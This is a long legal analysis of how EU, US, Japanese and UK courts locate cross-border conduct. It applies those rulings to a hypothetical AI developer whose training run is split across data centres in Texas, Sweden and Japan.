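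Scholars disagree about how much this changes. Hess (2025), in *The CJEU Acting as a Lawmaker*, accuses the court of replacing the words of Article 7(2) with a new test and practically overruling almost fifty years of its own decisions. He objects to the court's justification rather than the outcome as such, because the court relied on little more than effectiveness and the sound administration of justice when a revision of the Regulation was already under way. He also expects claimants to shop for a favourable local court, and asks whether the court will now reinterpret other parts of the Regulation in the same way. A commenter on his post, writing from an English perspective, thought the change minor because it only shifted attention from the town to the country.

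Sladič reads the judgment as an adaptation for collective lawsuits. A foundation that sues for a group is not a victim, so it has no place of damage. In his view, the court looked for the harmed group and used the group's common injury to connect the case to the Netherlands, much as Canadian courts have done in class actions. If he is right, a single publisher suing for its own losses would gain little from paragraph 62.

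Gilles Cuniberti takes another view in *A Different Reading of Apple Nederland Store*, on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law. He thinks choosing the country was easy, because the store targeted one country and most of its buyers probably lived there. He adds that the case would have been much harder if the store had not focused on a single country. He accepts that the court was making law when it chose among Dutch districts, but says it had been doing so since it first used the Regulation to allocate cases within a country.

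Cuniberti's reading fits paragraph 62 best, since every fact in that paragraph ties the store to the Dutch market. The judgment depends on how Apple designed this particular store and is more cautious than the CJEU's official summary, *The Netherlands courts have jurisdiction to hear a representative action* (2025), which states flatly that the virtual space "is" the entire Dutch territory. Sladič is right that paragraphs 63 to 66 add a second limit, because they excuse the court from locating individual victims only when an organisation sues for a group.

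On either reading, the judgment does little to help locate a training run. Chips in Texas, Sweden and Japan that exchange changes to a model's weights have no customers or language, and nobody designed the exchange for a national market. The judgment could matter for harm from the finished model, for example if a developer sold a Swedish version to users with Swedish accounts. A single chatbot offered worldwide in fifty languages would be closer to Cuniberti's hard case. The judgment also shows that a "place" in this area of law can be a whole country, so a claimant does not always have to name a town or building.

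The CJEU did not decide where the causal event took place, because the place of the damage was enough to establish jurisdiction. The Amsterdam court had already found that Apple's alleged abuse of market power took place in the Netherlands. It relied on case law that locates such an abuse where a company puts it into practice, for instance by offering unfair prices in a market. European law therefore does not always locate a wrong where the decision behind it was made. A claimant might argue that a developer puts its plan into practice at the data centres, but the case law concerns dealings with a market, and training a model involves no such dealings.

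### The defendant's home when no place will do

Apple's argument in paragraph 67 relied on the idea that some events have no place that can be used to decide jurisdiction. The CJEU answered by citing *Besix* (2002), where it had accepted that idea for one kind of promise. Besix, a Belgian company, and WABAG, a German one, agreed in 1984 to bid together for a contract to supply water to eleven urban centres in Cameroon, and each promised not to work with anyone else on the bid. A sister company of WABAG then submitted a rival bid with a Finnish partner and won part of the work. Besix sued in Brussels for 80 million Belgian francs.

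For contracts, the relevant rule gave jurisdiction to the courts for the place where the defendant should have performed its obligation. WABAG had promised not to do something anywhere in the world, so it had to keep the promise in every state. Besix argued that this included Belgium, where the partners had prepared their bid. The ECJ refused to accept just any of these places, because the claimant could then pick whichever court suited it and the defendant could not foresee the choice. It also rejected the place of the breach, partly because a company might break such a promise in several states. It held that an obligation of this sort "is not capable of being identified with a specific place".

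The special rule therefore did not apply, and Besix had to rely on the general one, which allowed it to sue the German companies in Germany. The ECJ called the defendant's domicile "a certain and reliable criterion" and noted that defendants can defend themselves more easily there. So the companies could still be sued over an obligation that the court agreed had no specific place.

*Besix* needs some care as a precedent for torts, because the contract rule required a single place of performance, whereas the tort rule allows several places of damage, as in *Hejduk*. The Apple judgment connects the two rules only by analogy, and the court did not need to fall back on the defendant's domicile there because it could treat the Netherlands as the place of damage. But the general rule in Article 4 applies to torts directly, so a claimant may sue a defendant at its domicile even when the harmful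 event clearly occurred elsewhere.

### The publisher's claim against the Paris developer

Suppose the Swedish publisher wants to know where it can sue the developer for copying its books. It values its losses at €10 million, of which €6 million arose in Sweden, €3 million in Finland and €1 million in France.

The place of the causal event is probably Paris, where the developer is established and decided to carry out the training run. The same is true in the hourly variant. But the publisher gains nothing from this, because the developer is also domiciled in France.

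If a court did look at the computation, the number of sites would help the developer little. Article 7(2) allocates cases only among courts in the EU, and Sweden is the only one of the three sites in the EU. More of the computation ran in Texas, but a European regulation cannot give a Texas court jurisdiction. The argument that no site predominates would be stronger if the run were divided among Sweden, Finland and Spain.

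The publisher could sue in Sweden as the place of the damage. If people in Sweden can use the model to obtain passages from the books, the case resembles *Hejduk*, and the Swedish court could award up to €6 million. The publisher would have to claim the other €4 million elsewhere. If the model never reproduces the text, there is no accessible copy to rely on, but the publisher might argue that copying the 70 books processed at the Swedish data centre infringed its Swedish rights. *Hejduk* does not settle that point, because the claim there concerned pictures that the public could see. The English case *Getty Images v Stability AI* shows how much can depend on where the training happened.

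An association suing for all Swedish authors might invoke the Apple judgment. It would have to show that the developer aimed a version of its service specifically at Sweden and that Swedish law gave the association a comparable right to sue for the group. Even then, a court might limit the judgment to competition law, because the CJEU relied partly on that law to explain why one court should hear the whole case.

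The defendant's domicile is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. A French court could hear the claim for the full €10 million without first deciding whether the run happened in Paris, in Sweden or at all three sites. The publisher would lose the convenience of suing at home.

These results weaken the developer's argument from the phrase "definite and identifiable place". The court in *Wintersteiger* rejected the server's location and used the phrase to select a different place. A developer that used it to contest a Swedish court's jurisdiction would therefore be arguing for a French court's jurisdiction. The phrase is even less useful against the European Commission, whose powers depend on the EU AI Act's own scope rules. If the Commission applied the test anyway, the result would be the developer's office in Paris, where the Commission could easily request a report.

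If the developer is instead established only in California, Article 4 provides no European home court and Article 7(2) does not apply. In the Apple case, the Amsterdam court applied the Regulation to the Irish subsidiary that distributed the apps, but Dutch national law to the American parent, Apple Inc. A Swedish court would likewise have to apply Swedish rules to a Californian developer, even if every chip in the run had been in Sweden.

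## Conduct elements and statutory focus in United States law

The Paris developer's use of a data centre in Texas could also expose it to American federal law. Courts there ask separately which of the 94 federal districts can try a crime (venue) and whether a federal statute covers conduct that took place partly abroad (reach). If a fraudster in Ohio cheats a pensioner in Iowa, federal law clearly applies and only venue is in doubt. If the pensioner is in Canada, Ohio is the obvious venue, but a court may have to decide whether the statute covers frauds on people abroad.

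### Finding the district of a crime

The Constitution requires prosecutors to try a crime where the accused committed it. In the Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan traces this rule to Parliament's laws for sending colonists accused of treason to England for trial, a practice the Declaration of Independence lists among its complaints. Article III of the Constitution therefore requires a trial in the state of the crime, and the Sixth Amendment requires a jury from that state and district. Both clauses cover only criminal trials. Congress decides by statute where the government may bring a civil suit, such as one for a civil penalty.

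Neither clause explains how to determine where a crime took place, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Johnston v. United States* (1956). The usual test comes from *United States v. Anderson* (1946), in which the Court held that the place of a crime depends on the nature of the crime and the location of the acts that make it up. Anderson's draft board ordered him to report to Fort Lewis, an army post in Washington State that was in a different district from the board. He went, but refused to take the oath that would have made him a soldier. His crime was refusing to join the army, and he had refused at Fort Lewis, so the trial belonged in that district.

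When a federal crime consists of acts in several districts, section 3237(a) of title 18 of the United States Code lets prosecutors try it in any district where it was "begun, continued, or completed". For a conspiracy, they may choose any district in which a member did something to advance the plan.

American law can therefore accept many places for an act, whereas the court in *Wintersteiger* looked for one. Suppose Congress made it a crime to carry out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP without a licence, and the developer moved its Swedish work to Iowa and its Japanese work to Oregon. The computation would take place in three American districts, with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. Prosecutors could choose any of them, even Oregon, which has the smallest share. In the hourly variant, they would need evidence that a site had done some of the work, but not that anyone knew in advance that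 it would. In the original example, the only American site is in Texas, so the trial would take place in the district that contains that data centre.

### Email addresses from New Jersey

The proper district is harder to identify for computer crimes because the offender, the machine and the victim may all be in different states, as in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey.

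In 2010, AT&T's website made it easier for iPad owners to log in by reading the iPad's SIM card number and filling in the owner's email address. Daniel Spitler found that if he changed one digit of the number, the site displayed a stranger's email address. He wrote a program to try numbers automatically, and Andrew Auernheimer helped him improve it. Between 5 and 8 June, the program collected 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave the list to a reporter at the news site Gawker.

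Spitler was in San Francisco and Auernheimer in Fayetteville, Arkansas. AT&T's servers were in Dallas and Atlanta. Prosecutors nevertheless charged Auernheimer in New Jersey, where about 4,500 of the owners (4%) lived. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

The Third Circuit vacated the conviction because the trial had taken place in the wrong district. It distinguished conduct elements, which are things the accused must do, from circumstance elements, which are facts that must exist when the accused does them. In an earlier case, a woman had laundered money in Florida that came from drug sales in Missouri. The money's criminal origin was a circumstance that prosecutors had to prove, but she could not be tried in Missouri because she had done none of the laundering there. Under a law that covered only developers with revenue above $500 million, the revenue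 would likewise be a circumstance, so the location of the office that recorded it would not determine venue.

Auernheimer's main charge was conspiracy to violate a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that has two conduct elements, accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Nobody had done either in New Jersey. To raise the offence from a misdemeanour to a felony, prosecutors also alleged a breach of New Jersey's computer crime law. That law required access and disclosure, which had also happened elsewhere.

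The government replied that the crime had affected thousands of people in New Jersey. The court accepted that effects can determine venue when the statute makes them part of the crime. For example, another provision of the same Act punishes accessing a computer and recklessly causing damage, so prosecutors might try that crime wherever the damage occurs. But the crime of obtaining information is complete even if the offender deletes the data immediately and the victim never finds out.

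The government also argued that Auernheimer had failed to get permission from each owner in New Jersey. The court answered that a failure to act can establish venue only if the law already required the act, as with filing tax returns. A compute-reporting law would create such a duty.

Unlike the court in *Wintersteiger*, the Third Circuit gave weight to the location of the servers, relying on the fact that AT&T's were in Dallas and Atlanta and none was in New Jersey. The courts differed because the European case concerned the use of a trade mark, whereas Auernheimer was accused of getting into a computer. If someone in Paris used stolen passwords to enter the developer's machines in Texas, their location would be a strong reason to hold the trial in Texas. The Third Circuit only had to rule out New Jersey, so it did not decide whether Dallas or Atlanta would have been a proper venue.

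The opinion also discusses a safeguard from the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York. Judges there may ask whether a district has "substantial contacts" with the crime, and they look for some sense in which the defendant freely chose the district. This check can only rule out a district that would otherwise qualify. In the hourly variant with three American sites, the developer could object that software, not a person, sent a given piece of work to Oregon. The objection is weak because the developer chose Oregon as one of the sites where the software could send work.

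### A false invoice in Seattle

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, later allowed the intended effects of a crime to determine venue. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Abouammo* on 11 June 2026.

Ahmad Abouammo worked for Twitter in San Francisco, where he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who used the platform. The official paid him $300,000. Abouammo then moved to Seattle and started a consulting business. When two FBI agents from San Francisco visited him at home there, he told them the money was for consulting. They asked for proof, so he went upstairs, created a false invoice and emailed it to one of them while they waited. Back in San Francisco, the agents saw from the file's date and time that he had made it during their visit.

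Prosecutors charged Abouammo in San Francisco under section 1519 of title 18, which makes it a crime to falsify a document with intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that the statute's reference to intent made the "contemplated effects" part of the conduct, and Abouammo had meant to obstruct an investigation in San Francisco. The Cato Institute's *Abouammo v. United States*, a summary of its brief supporting him, warned that this reasoning could make Washington, D.C., a venue for almost any federal falsification case, because nearly every agency has investigators there.

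The Supreme Court held that only the district containing Seattle could try him for this crime. Falsifying the document is the only act that section 1519 prohibits. A person who makes a false invoice with the required intent commits the crime even if he then leaves it in a drawer. The intent to obstruct an investigation does not add a second location, because it does not change where the person falsifies the document. The invoice's arrival in California made no difference, since the statute did not require him to send it.

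If an employee at the Texas data centre altered the training log to mislead a federal agency in Washington, the decision would require prosecutors to bring the section 1519 case in Texas. The same reasoning would probably apply to a law against training a model with intent to attack American power stations. Prosecutors could bring that case in the district with the chips, but could bring it in the district with the intended target only if the developer also did something there that the law prohibited.

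The court did not decide what happens when Congress writes a special venue rule for a crime, as Congress has for some other obstruction offences. It said that Congress's view may influence the analysis but does not settle what the Constitution means. A statute that allowed trials for unlicensed training wherever the licensing agency sits might therefore face a constitutional challenge. The court also did not decide where prosecutors can try crimes that require actual obstruction, in which an effect on the investigation is part of the offence. It did not revisit the special venue rule for conspiracies, having rejected the government's claim that section 1519 creates a similar preparatory crime.

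Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, expects in *SCOTUS Confines 1519 Venue for Document Falsification Charges* (2026) that the reasoning will cover any federal statute that prohibits one act, requires a particular intent and does not require a result. Arnold & Porter, another firm, stresses in *Supreme Court Narrows Venue for Falsification Charges* (2026) that the court called its holding "discrete" and that important questions remain. Caution seems right in applying the ruling to reporting laws, because submitting a false report is a different act from creating one. *Lombardo* and *Travis*, older Supreme Court cases on documents not filed or falsely filed, are closer to what reporting laws cover.

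### When a federal statute covers conduct abroad

Venue would not help a prosecutor if the statute did not cover the developer's conduct. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This presumption guides how courts read statutes and does not limit Congress's power to pass laws that reach conduct abroad. It also applies to civil claims, and most leading cases are civil.

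The Supreme Court set out the modern approach in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). The bank had bought HomeSide, a Florida company that collected mortgage payments for a fee. In 2001 the bank cut the value of HomeSide's assets by $450 million and then by another $1.75 billion, and the bank's share price fell. Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, alleging that HomeSide's managers had manipulated financial models in Florida to make HomeSide look more valuable than it was.

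The relevant provision prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and nothing in it indicates that it applies abroad. The investors argued that this did not matter because the deception had happened in Florida. The court disagreed, writing that the presumption against applying statutes abroad would be a "craven watchdog" if any domestic activity were enough to overcome it. It held that the statute's focus was the purchase and sale of securities. These purchases had taken place in Australia, so the suit failed.

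The court contrasted this provision with the federal law on wire fraud, which punishes a scheme to defraud whether or not anyone buys securities. It had earlier upheld the wire fraud convictions of smugglers who ordered liquor by phone from a shop in Maryland to evade Canadian taxes. Their crime was complete once they carried out the scheme inside the United States, even though the victim was the Canadian government.

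*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) turned this approach into a test with two steps. William Dodge quotes it in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct*. In substance, it runs as follows:

1. Does the provision clearly apply to conduct abroad? If it does, a court may apply it there, within any limits that Congress set.
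2. If it does not, what is its focus, and where did the conduct relevant to that focus occur? If that conduct occurred in the United States, the case may proceed even if other conduct took place abroad. If it occurred abroad, the case fails whatever else happened in the United States.

In that case, the European Community accused the tobacco company RJR Nabisco of selling cigarettes to criminal organisations and accepting the proceeds of their crimes. According to *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, the complaint alleged that managers "directed and controlled" the scheme from the company's American headquarters. The suit still failed, because the court held that the provision letting private parties claim damages for racketeering covered only injuries suffered in the United States. Other parts of the statute do cover some foreign conduct, so a court must apply the test to each provision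 separately.

The Supreme Court justices later disagreed about the second step in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic Int'l, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American company, makes remote controls for construction equipment. Abitron, its former distributor in Europe, began selling its own products under Hetronic's brand. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for sales worldwide, although only 3% of those sales were destined for the United States. All nine justices agreed that the award could not stand.

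In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), five Supreme Court justices held that the conduct relevant to the Lanham Act was the "use in commerce" of the trade mark, which had to take place in the United States. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other four, thought the statute's focus was consumer confusion, so the Act could apply to a foreign company's conduct abroad if it was likely to confuse consumers in the United States.

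### The Texas share under four kinds of statute

If Congress passed a law on training runs above 10^26 FLOP that did not clearly apply abroad, a judge would have to identify the law's focus. Phrases such as "any developer" or "any training run" would not be clear enough, because the court has held that general words like "any" do not overcome the presumption. The table shows how the result for the original run in Texas, Sweden and Japan could change with the law's focus.

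| Focus of the law | Relevant conduct | Does the law apply? | If every chip were in Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Operations at all three sites | Uncertain | It would not apply |
| Directing a run | Decisions in Paris | Probably not | No change |
| Releasing a model | Offering it in California and New York | Probably | No change |
| Informing the government | Sending, or failing to send, a report | Depends on where a failure to report occurs | No change |

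The answer for computing is uncertain because the relevant conduct crosses borders. The two-step test covers conduct that took place either in the United States or abroad, but it does not explain how to treat conduct that took place in both. A prosecutor would point out that a large part of the regulated activity happened in Texas. The developer would answer that the law covers runs above 10^26 FLOP and that the computing done in Texas came to only 4.8×10^25, less than half of that amount. The liquor case would support the developer, because the crime there was complete inside the United States. The developer's answer would fail if 90% of the run, or 1.08×10^26 FLOP, had taken place in Texas. In the hourly variant, the developer might not know in advance whether the Texas share would exceed the threshold, but it could program the software to limit the work sent there.

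Venue and the statute's reach are therefore separate questions. The Texas share of the run is enough to place a trial in Texas, because a trial may take place wherever part of the prohibited conduct occurred, but it may not be enough to bring the run within the statute.

If the statute's focus is directing a run, the computation in Texas resembles the deception in Florida, because it happens in the United States but isn't the conduct that matters. A developer whose managers and engineers ran everything from San Francisco could fall under the law even if it used no chips in the United States. An American headquarters would not always be enough, though. In a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court required more domestic conduct than general corporate activity. A San Francisco board that approved a budget while researchers in Zurich planned and ran the training might have a good defence.

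A law on releasing models would probably apply to the Paris developer, wherever it trained its model, because it offers the model to people in two American states. The developer might argue that it makes the offer from Paris. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority in *Abitron*, wrote separately that a company can use a trade mark wherever the mark identifies the source of goods in commerce, and that a website might be enough. Her reasoning depends on the definition of "use in commerce" in trade mark law, but a court could reason similarly about a model sold to Californians.

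The justices' disagreement matters for a reporting law. Under Justice Sotomayor's approach, a court could find that the law's focus is the government's knowledge of large runs, and the law would apply because the government is in the United States. The majority's approach requires relevant conduct in the United States, so the court would have to decide where a company is when it fails to send a report. Neither approach requires the run itself to have a definite place. The federal cases therefore give little support to the developer's first premise, that a reporting duty needs a harmful act in the territory, although the majority does require some relevant conduct there.

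These cases concern Acts of Congress. They do not directly determine the reach of statutes passed by California or New York.

### Whether judges can choose the focus they want

A judge who can freely describe a statute's focus can also choose the result. O'Sullivan, in *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, calls the focus test "of questionable legitimacy" and urges Congress to act. *Morrison's flawed "focus" test and the transnational application* adds that the overwhelming majority of federal criminal statutes do not specify where they apply, so whether they apply to cross-border conduct depends on what judges decide their focus is. Lower courts have also had to identify a focus in disputes over warrants for data held abroad.

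*Abitron* shows how easily lawyers can disagree about a statute's focus. Abitron argued that the provisions focused on the infringing use of trade marks. Hetronic argued that they focused on protecting a brand's goodwill and preventing confusion, and the US government argued that they focused only on confusion. A law that required developers to report large training runs could cause a similar dispute. The government would say the law focused on information, while the Paris developer would say it focused on directing training runs.

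In *Morrison*, the Supreme Court replied that the earlier approach had been worse. For decades, lower courts had tried to guess whether Congress would have wanted a statute to apply to a particular foreign fraud, and their tests had become complex and unpredictable. A statute's focus at least has to come from its wording. The securities provision, for example, punishes deception only in connection with certain purchases and sales.

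The majority in *Abitron* went further and made the location of conduct decisive. It said the relevant conduct was the use of the mark in commerce under whichever focus the parties preferred, so the choice of focus could not change the outcome. If courts looked at focus alone, almost any claim about foreign conduct could be "repackaged" as a domestic one.

Justice Sotomayor called this "a myopic conduct-only test" and argued that it would frustrate Congress when a statute aims to do something other than regulate conduct. Dodge, who had filed a brief supporting her position, agrees with her that *RJR Nabisco* required only an injury in the United States, wherever the conduct behind it took place. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Two New Supreme Court Decisions on the Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* concludes that the doctrine has strayed from its goals of providing clarity and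 limiting judges' discretion.

The majority's reply works well if a statute names an act that can happen in only one place. For other statutes, the disagreement about focus becomes a disagreement about conduct. Justice Jackson imagined a German company that sells handbags in Germany with a mark resembling an American brand. American students buy some and take them home. The company is not using the mark in American commerce while the students carry the bags. Six weeks later the students resell them, and the company is then using the mark in American commerce, although it has done nothing new.

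The word "train" is at least as flexible, since it could cover the decisions in Paris or the computation in Texas. A developer that rents its machines could argue that the data-centre operator does the computing and the developer only gives instructions.

Congress could remove much of this freedom by defining the statute's terms. It might state that a developer trains a model wherever the computation takes place, and that the law covers a run if any part of it happens in the United States. Congress has responded to a court ruling in this way before. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that the federal law against employment discrimination did not protect an American citizen working abroad for an American company, and Congress amended the law that year to apply abroad in specified cases.

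## Patent and copyright cases on systems that cross borders

The word "train" leaves open whether a developer acts where it gives instructions or where the chips carry them out. Judges in patent cases have faced the same problem with "use" and "make". A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention only in the country that grants it, so an American patent on a coffee machine does not stop anyone from building the machine in Mexico. Copyright also applies country by country. If a company has servers in one country and customers in another, a court hearing an infringement claim may have to decide whether the company used or made the protected thing in the country whose law protects it.

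Patent and copyright infringement cases are private claims, so they do not settle what a regulator may do. But they decide whether a country's law covers conduct that took place partly abroad, which the Paris developer would dispute in a case about a missing report. The European judgments on the place of a harmful event do not address that question, because they decide only which court hears a case.

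### An email relay in Canada

Research In Motion (RIM), a company in Waterloo, Ontario, sold the BlackBerry, a handheld device that received email over a wireless network. NTP owned American patents on a way of connecting ordinary email to radio networks, and it sued RIM in Virginia in 2001. A jury found that RIM had infringed the patents, and the trial court awarded NTP about $53.7 million.

The case went to the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents. An early opinion there, *NTP, Inc. v. Research in Motion, Ltd* (2004), describes how a message travelled. When an email arrived for a customer, software on the customer's computer or mail server copied and encrypted it, then sent it to the Relay, a RIM facility in Canada. The Relay translated the message and passed it to a partner's wireless network, which delivered it to the handheld. An email from one desk in Chicago to a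 BlackBerry at the next desk could therefore pass through Canada.

American law forbids using a patented invention "within the United States" without permission. RIM argued that this required the whole system to be in the country, and that the Relay was the system's "control point". The court withdrew its early opinion and revised its treatment of this argument. Its final opinion, *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), gave different answers for the two types of claim in NTP's patents. A claim is a numbered sentence in a patent that defines what the owner can stop others from doing. Some of NTP's claims described a system, meaning a set of connected machines, and others described a method, meaning a series of steps.

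For the system claims, the court relied on *Decca v. United States* (1976), which concerned a radio navigation system that needed three transmitting stations, one of them in Norway. The earlier court had found it hard to decide whether the United States had "made" the system at home, but easier to decide where it was used, because the government owned the equipment, controlled it from the United States and benefited from it there. The Federal Circuit turned this into a general rule that a person uses a system where they control it and benefit from it. RIM's American customers sent and read messages on handheld devices in the United States, so they used the system there, even though part of it was in Canada.

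For the method claims, the court held that a person uses a method within the United States only if every step takes place there. Several of NTP's method claims included a step that only the Relay performed, so RIM's customers could not have infringed those claims, however much they controlled and benefited from the messages.

### Why the system and the method came apart

The court reasoned that the parts of a system work collectively, so it makes sense to ask where the whole system serves its user. Someone who makes a phone call in Detroit is using the phone network in Detroit, even if the exchange is across the river in Canada. A method, however, consists only of its steps. If a baker mixes and shapes the dough in Detroit but bakes it in Canada, nobody has carried out the full recipe in Detroit.

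The court started from the established rule that nobody infringes a method claim without performing all its steps, but that rule does not imply that all the steps must take place in one country. RIM's system satisfied the rule by performing every step of those claims, one of them in Canada. The court could have asked who controlled the method and benefited from it, as it did for the system. Instead, it read "within the United States" as a condition on each step, so one foreign step defeated the claim.

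The same email, sent along the same route, was thus inside the United States under one of NTP's descriptions and partly outside it under another. One of NTP's patents also had claims that did not mention the Relay's function, so RIM's argument about Canada did not apply to them. A legislature drafting a reporting law could similarly leave the foreign parts of a run out of its definition.

A training run mostly resembles a method, because it is a long series of operations and a law that refers to "training a model" describes something a developer does rather than machines it has. Suppose an American patent covers a method of training copies of a model at three sites, sending the changes to a hub and averaging them there. If the Paris developer uses this method with its hub in Sweden, only some of the steps take place in Texas, so under the rule in *NTP* the developer does not infringe the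 American patent. If courts in Sweden and Japan applied the same rule to matching patents, the developer would not infringe those either, because no country contains every step.

The Federal Circuit treated the Relay as being in Canada, and the patent claims failed because the court read American law as requiring every step to take place in the United States. Under such a rule, a process spread over three countries could count as happening in none of them. This is the developer's best support for its argument that a distributed run has no definite place, but the court did not say that the method's location was missing or uncertain. A reporting law would have the same gap only if its drafters or a judge required every step to take place within the country.

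Even in patent law, the gap covers only methods that need more than one site. It would not cover a patent on an ordinary way of calculating errors and adjusting weights, because the Texas site would perform every step of that method by itself, many millions of times, and so would each of the other sites. Spreading the run would therefore expose the developer to patents in three countries instead of one.

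The chips, cables and hub could also count as a system. If so, the developer puts the system into service from Paris and receives the finished weights there, so the rule for systems points to France, even though the developer has no chips there. A Swedish patent owner might object that the hub controls the run because every merge passes through it. RIM made a similar argument about the Relay, without which the BlackBerry could not work, but the court still treated the customers as the people in control. The objection should also fail for the hub and for the software that moves work between sites in the hourly variant.

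### Comments on a Japanese screen

Japan's Supreme Court has gone further than the Federal Circuit by treating a system as made, and not only used, in a country that contained only part of it. Dwango, a Japanese company, held patents on ways of displaying viewers' comments on top of an online video. FC2, a Nevada company, offered video services with a similar feature to people in Japan. Dwango brought two cases, and the court decided both on 3 March 2025.

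The first case concerned a program that arranges video and comments so that viewers can tell them apart. When someone in Japan opened one of FC2's pages, a server in the United States sent the program to their device, which installed it automatically. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) had to decide whether FC2 and its Japanese service agent had "provided" the program in Japan.

In the second case, the patent covered a whole system of servers and viewers' devices that stops comments from overlapping. The web server was in the United States, and the comment server was also outside Japan. For some services, a third party ran the video server, which "may or may not be located in Japan", according to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Japan (2025). The court had to decide whether FC2 had "produced" the system in Japan each time the devices and servers connected.

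The lower courts had disagreed in both cases, for different reasons. Chambers and Partners reports that the Tokyo District Court dismissed the first case in 2018 because FC2's programs fell outside the patent, and that the Intellectual Property High Court found infringement in 2022. In the second case, the District Court held in 2022 that FC2 had not produced the system in Japan, because the servers were abroad. The High Court reversed that decision in 2023.

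The Supreme Court upheld both of the High Court's decisions. It accepted that a Japanese patent has effect only in Japan. But it said that sending information across borders had become extremely easy, and that the Patent Act would not serve its purpose of encouraging inventions if a foreign server always defeated a claim. A court should therefore view the conduct as a whole and ask whether it amounts to providing or producing the invention "substantially within the territory of Japan". For FC2, three circumstances led to the answer yes:

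- The process ran automatically when a person in Japan opened the page to use the service.
- The invention had its effect in Japan, where the viewer saw the rearranged comments.
- Nothing suggested that FC2's conduct had no economic impact on Dwango.

Given these facts, the court found "no special meaning" in the servers' being abroad, and it did not need to find out where the third party's video server was. This helps in the hourly variant, where a regulator may not know which machines did which part of the work, because an unknown location is a problem only if the rule depends on it.

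The court tied each result to the circumstances above without saying which of them was essential, and it did not say that the location of a server never matters. In both cases, people in Japan were using the service on devices in Japan. The third circumstance is weaker than it first looks, since the court did not require proof that Dwango had lost money. According to an article from AIPPI, an association of intellectual property lawyers, a company can be liable if the practical effects of its services occur in Japan. That is broader than the judgments, which also relied on how the process started and on its effect on the patent owner.

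The Paris developer's run would probably fail this test in Japan, although 3.0×10^25 FLOP of it takes place there. Nobody in Japan starts the run by opening a page, and the developer does not offer the finished model to Japanese customers. A Japanese patent owner could point to a lost licence fee, but that is only one of the three circumstances. If the Japanese site alone carried out a patented method, the patent owner would not need *Dwango*, because all of the infringement would take place in Japan. The judgments would become useful if the developer began answering questions from users in Japan on servers in Texas, because the answers would appear on screens in Japan.

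### A training claim without evidence of a place

Both patent cases concerned services that people were already using, whereas *Getty Images v Stability AI* began as a case about training. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of copying its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. UK copyright law covered such copying only if it took place in the UK.

Getty had no direct evidence that Stability had trained its model in the UK. Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, describe the claim as an inference from facts such as the company's registration in the UK and its employment of developers there. In 2023 Stability tried and failed to have the claim thrown out. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty later accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned the claim. The court therefore never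 decided whether training on copyright works is an infringement.

Stability's registration and its British developers might have satisfied a court that asked where the company decided or directed the training. They gave little support to a claim about copying, because developers in London can start a process that makes copies on a machine in another country. Getty offered these facts as evidence of where the hardware was, but the evidence was not strong enough.

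In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the main claim remaining before the High Court of England and Wales was about importing the finished model, alongside a dispute over trade marks. British law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes the hypothetical question behind Getty's claim, which was whether making the model's weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had made them in the UK. A rule of this type applies when the product enters the country and treats its foreign manufacture as if it had been local, so there is no need to establish where the training took place.

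The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, such as a set of weights. But she rejected the import claim because she found that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's pictures, as quoted in Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. Stability would have had the same defence if it had trained the model in Manchester and a shop had then sold it.

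In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the import claim. *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, by Pinsent Masons, reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Popple and Acton (2026) expect the appeal to depend on the meaning of "infringing copy". The law firm Slaughter and May points out that if the appeal judges accept Getty's reading of the phrase, they will still have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed copyright. A win for Getty could therefore lead to a ruling on training without proof that training took place in the UK.

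For now, the decision leaves developers a way to avoid British copyright. *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (University of London, 2026) concludes that British copyright law will not reach companies that train abroad. Pinsent Masons adds that copyright owners may still sue in the countries where the copying took place. A distributed run may involve copying in several countries. If the Swedish publisher's 200 books went to the sites in proportion to their computing, as assumed earlier, the Texas site copied 80, the Swedish site 70 and the Japanese site 50. If the publisher holds rights in all three countries, each country's law could apply to the copies made there. Training the model in one building would have exposed the developer to fewer countries' copyright laws.

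Getty lacked evidence, and the publisher could face the same problem, because it would need to obtain the developer's records to show which site processed its books. A regulator that can demand records would start from a better position than Getty did.

### Hardware, control and benefit

These cases use three criteria to locate conduct on machines. The first is where the hardware is, which was decisive for Getty's training claim and for NTP's method claims. The second is where people control the machines. The EU Court of Justice used a similar criterion in *Wintersteiger* when it chose the place where the advertiser made its decision. The third is where someone benefits from the machines' use. The Federal Circuit combined the second and third criteria, while the Japanese court gave most weight to what happened on the viewer's screen.

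| Criterion | Original run | Hourly variant | What the developer must change to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Texas, Sweden and Japan | The same three places, in shares nobody knows beforehand | Where its software sends the work |
| Control | Paris | Paris | Where the people who direct the run work |
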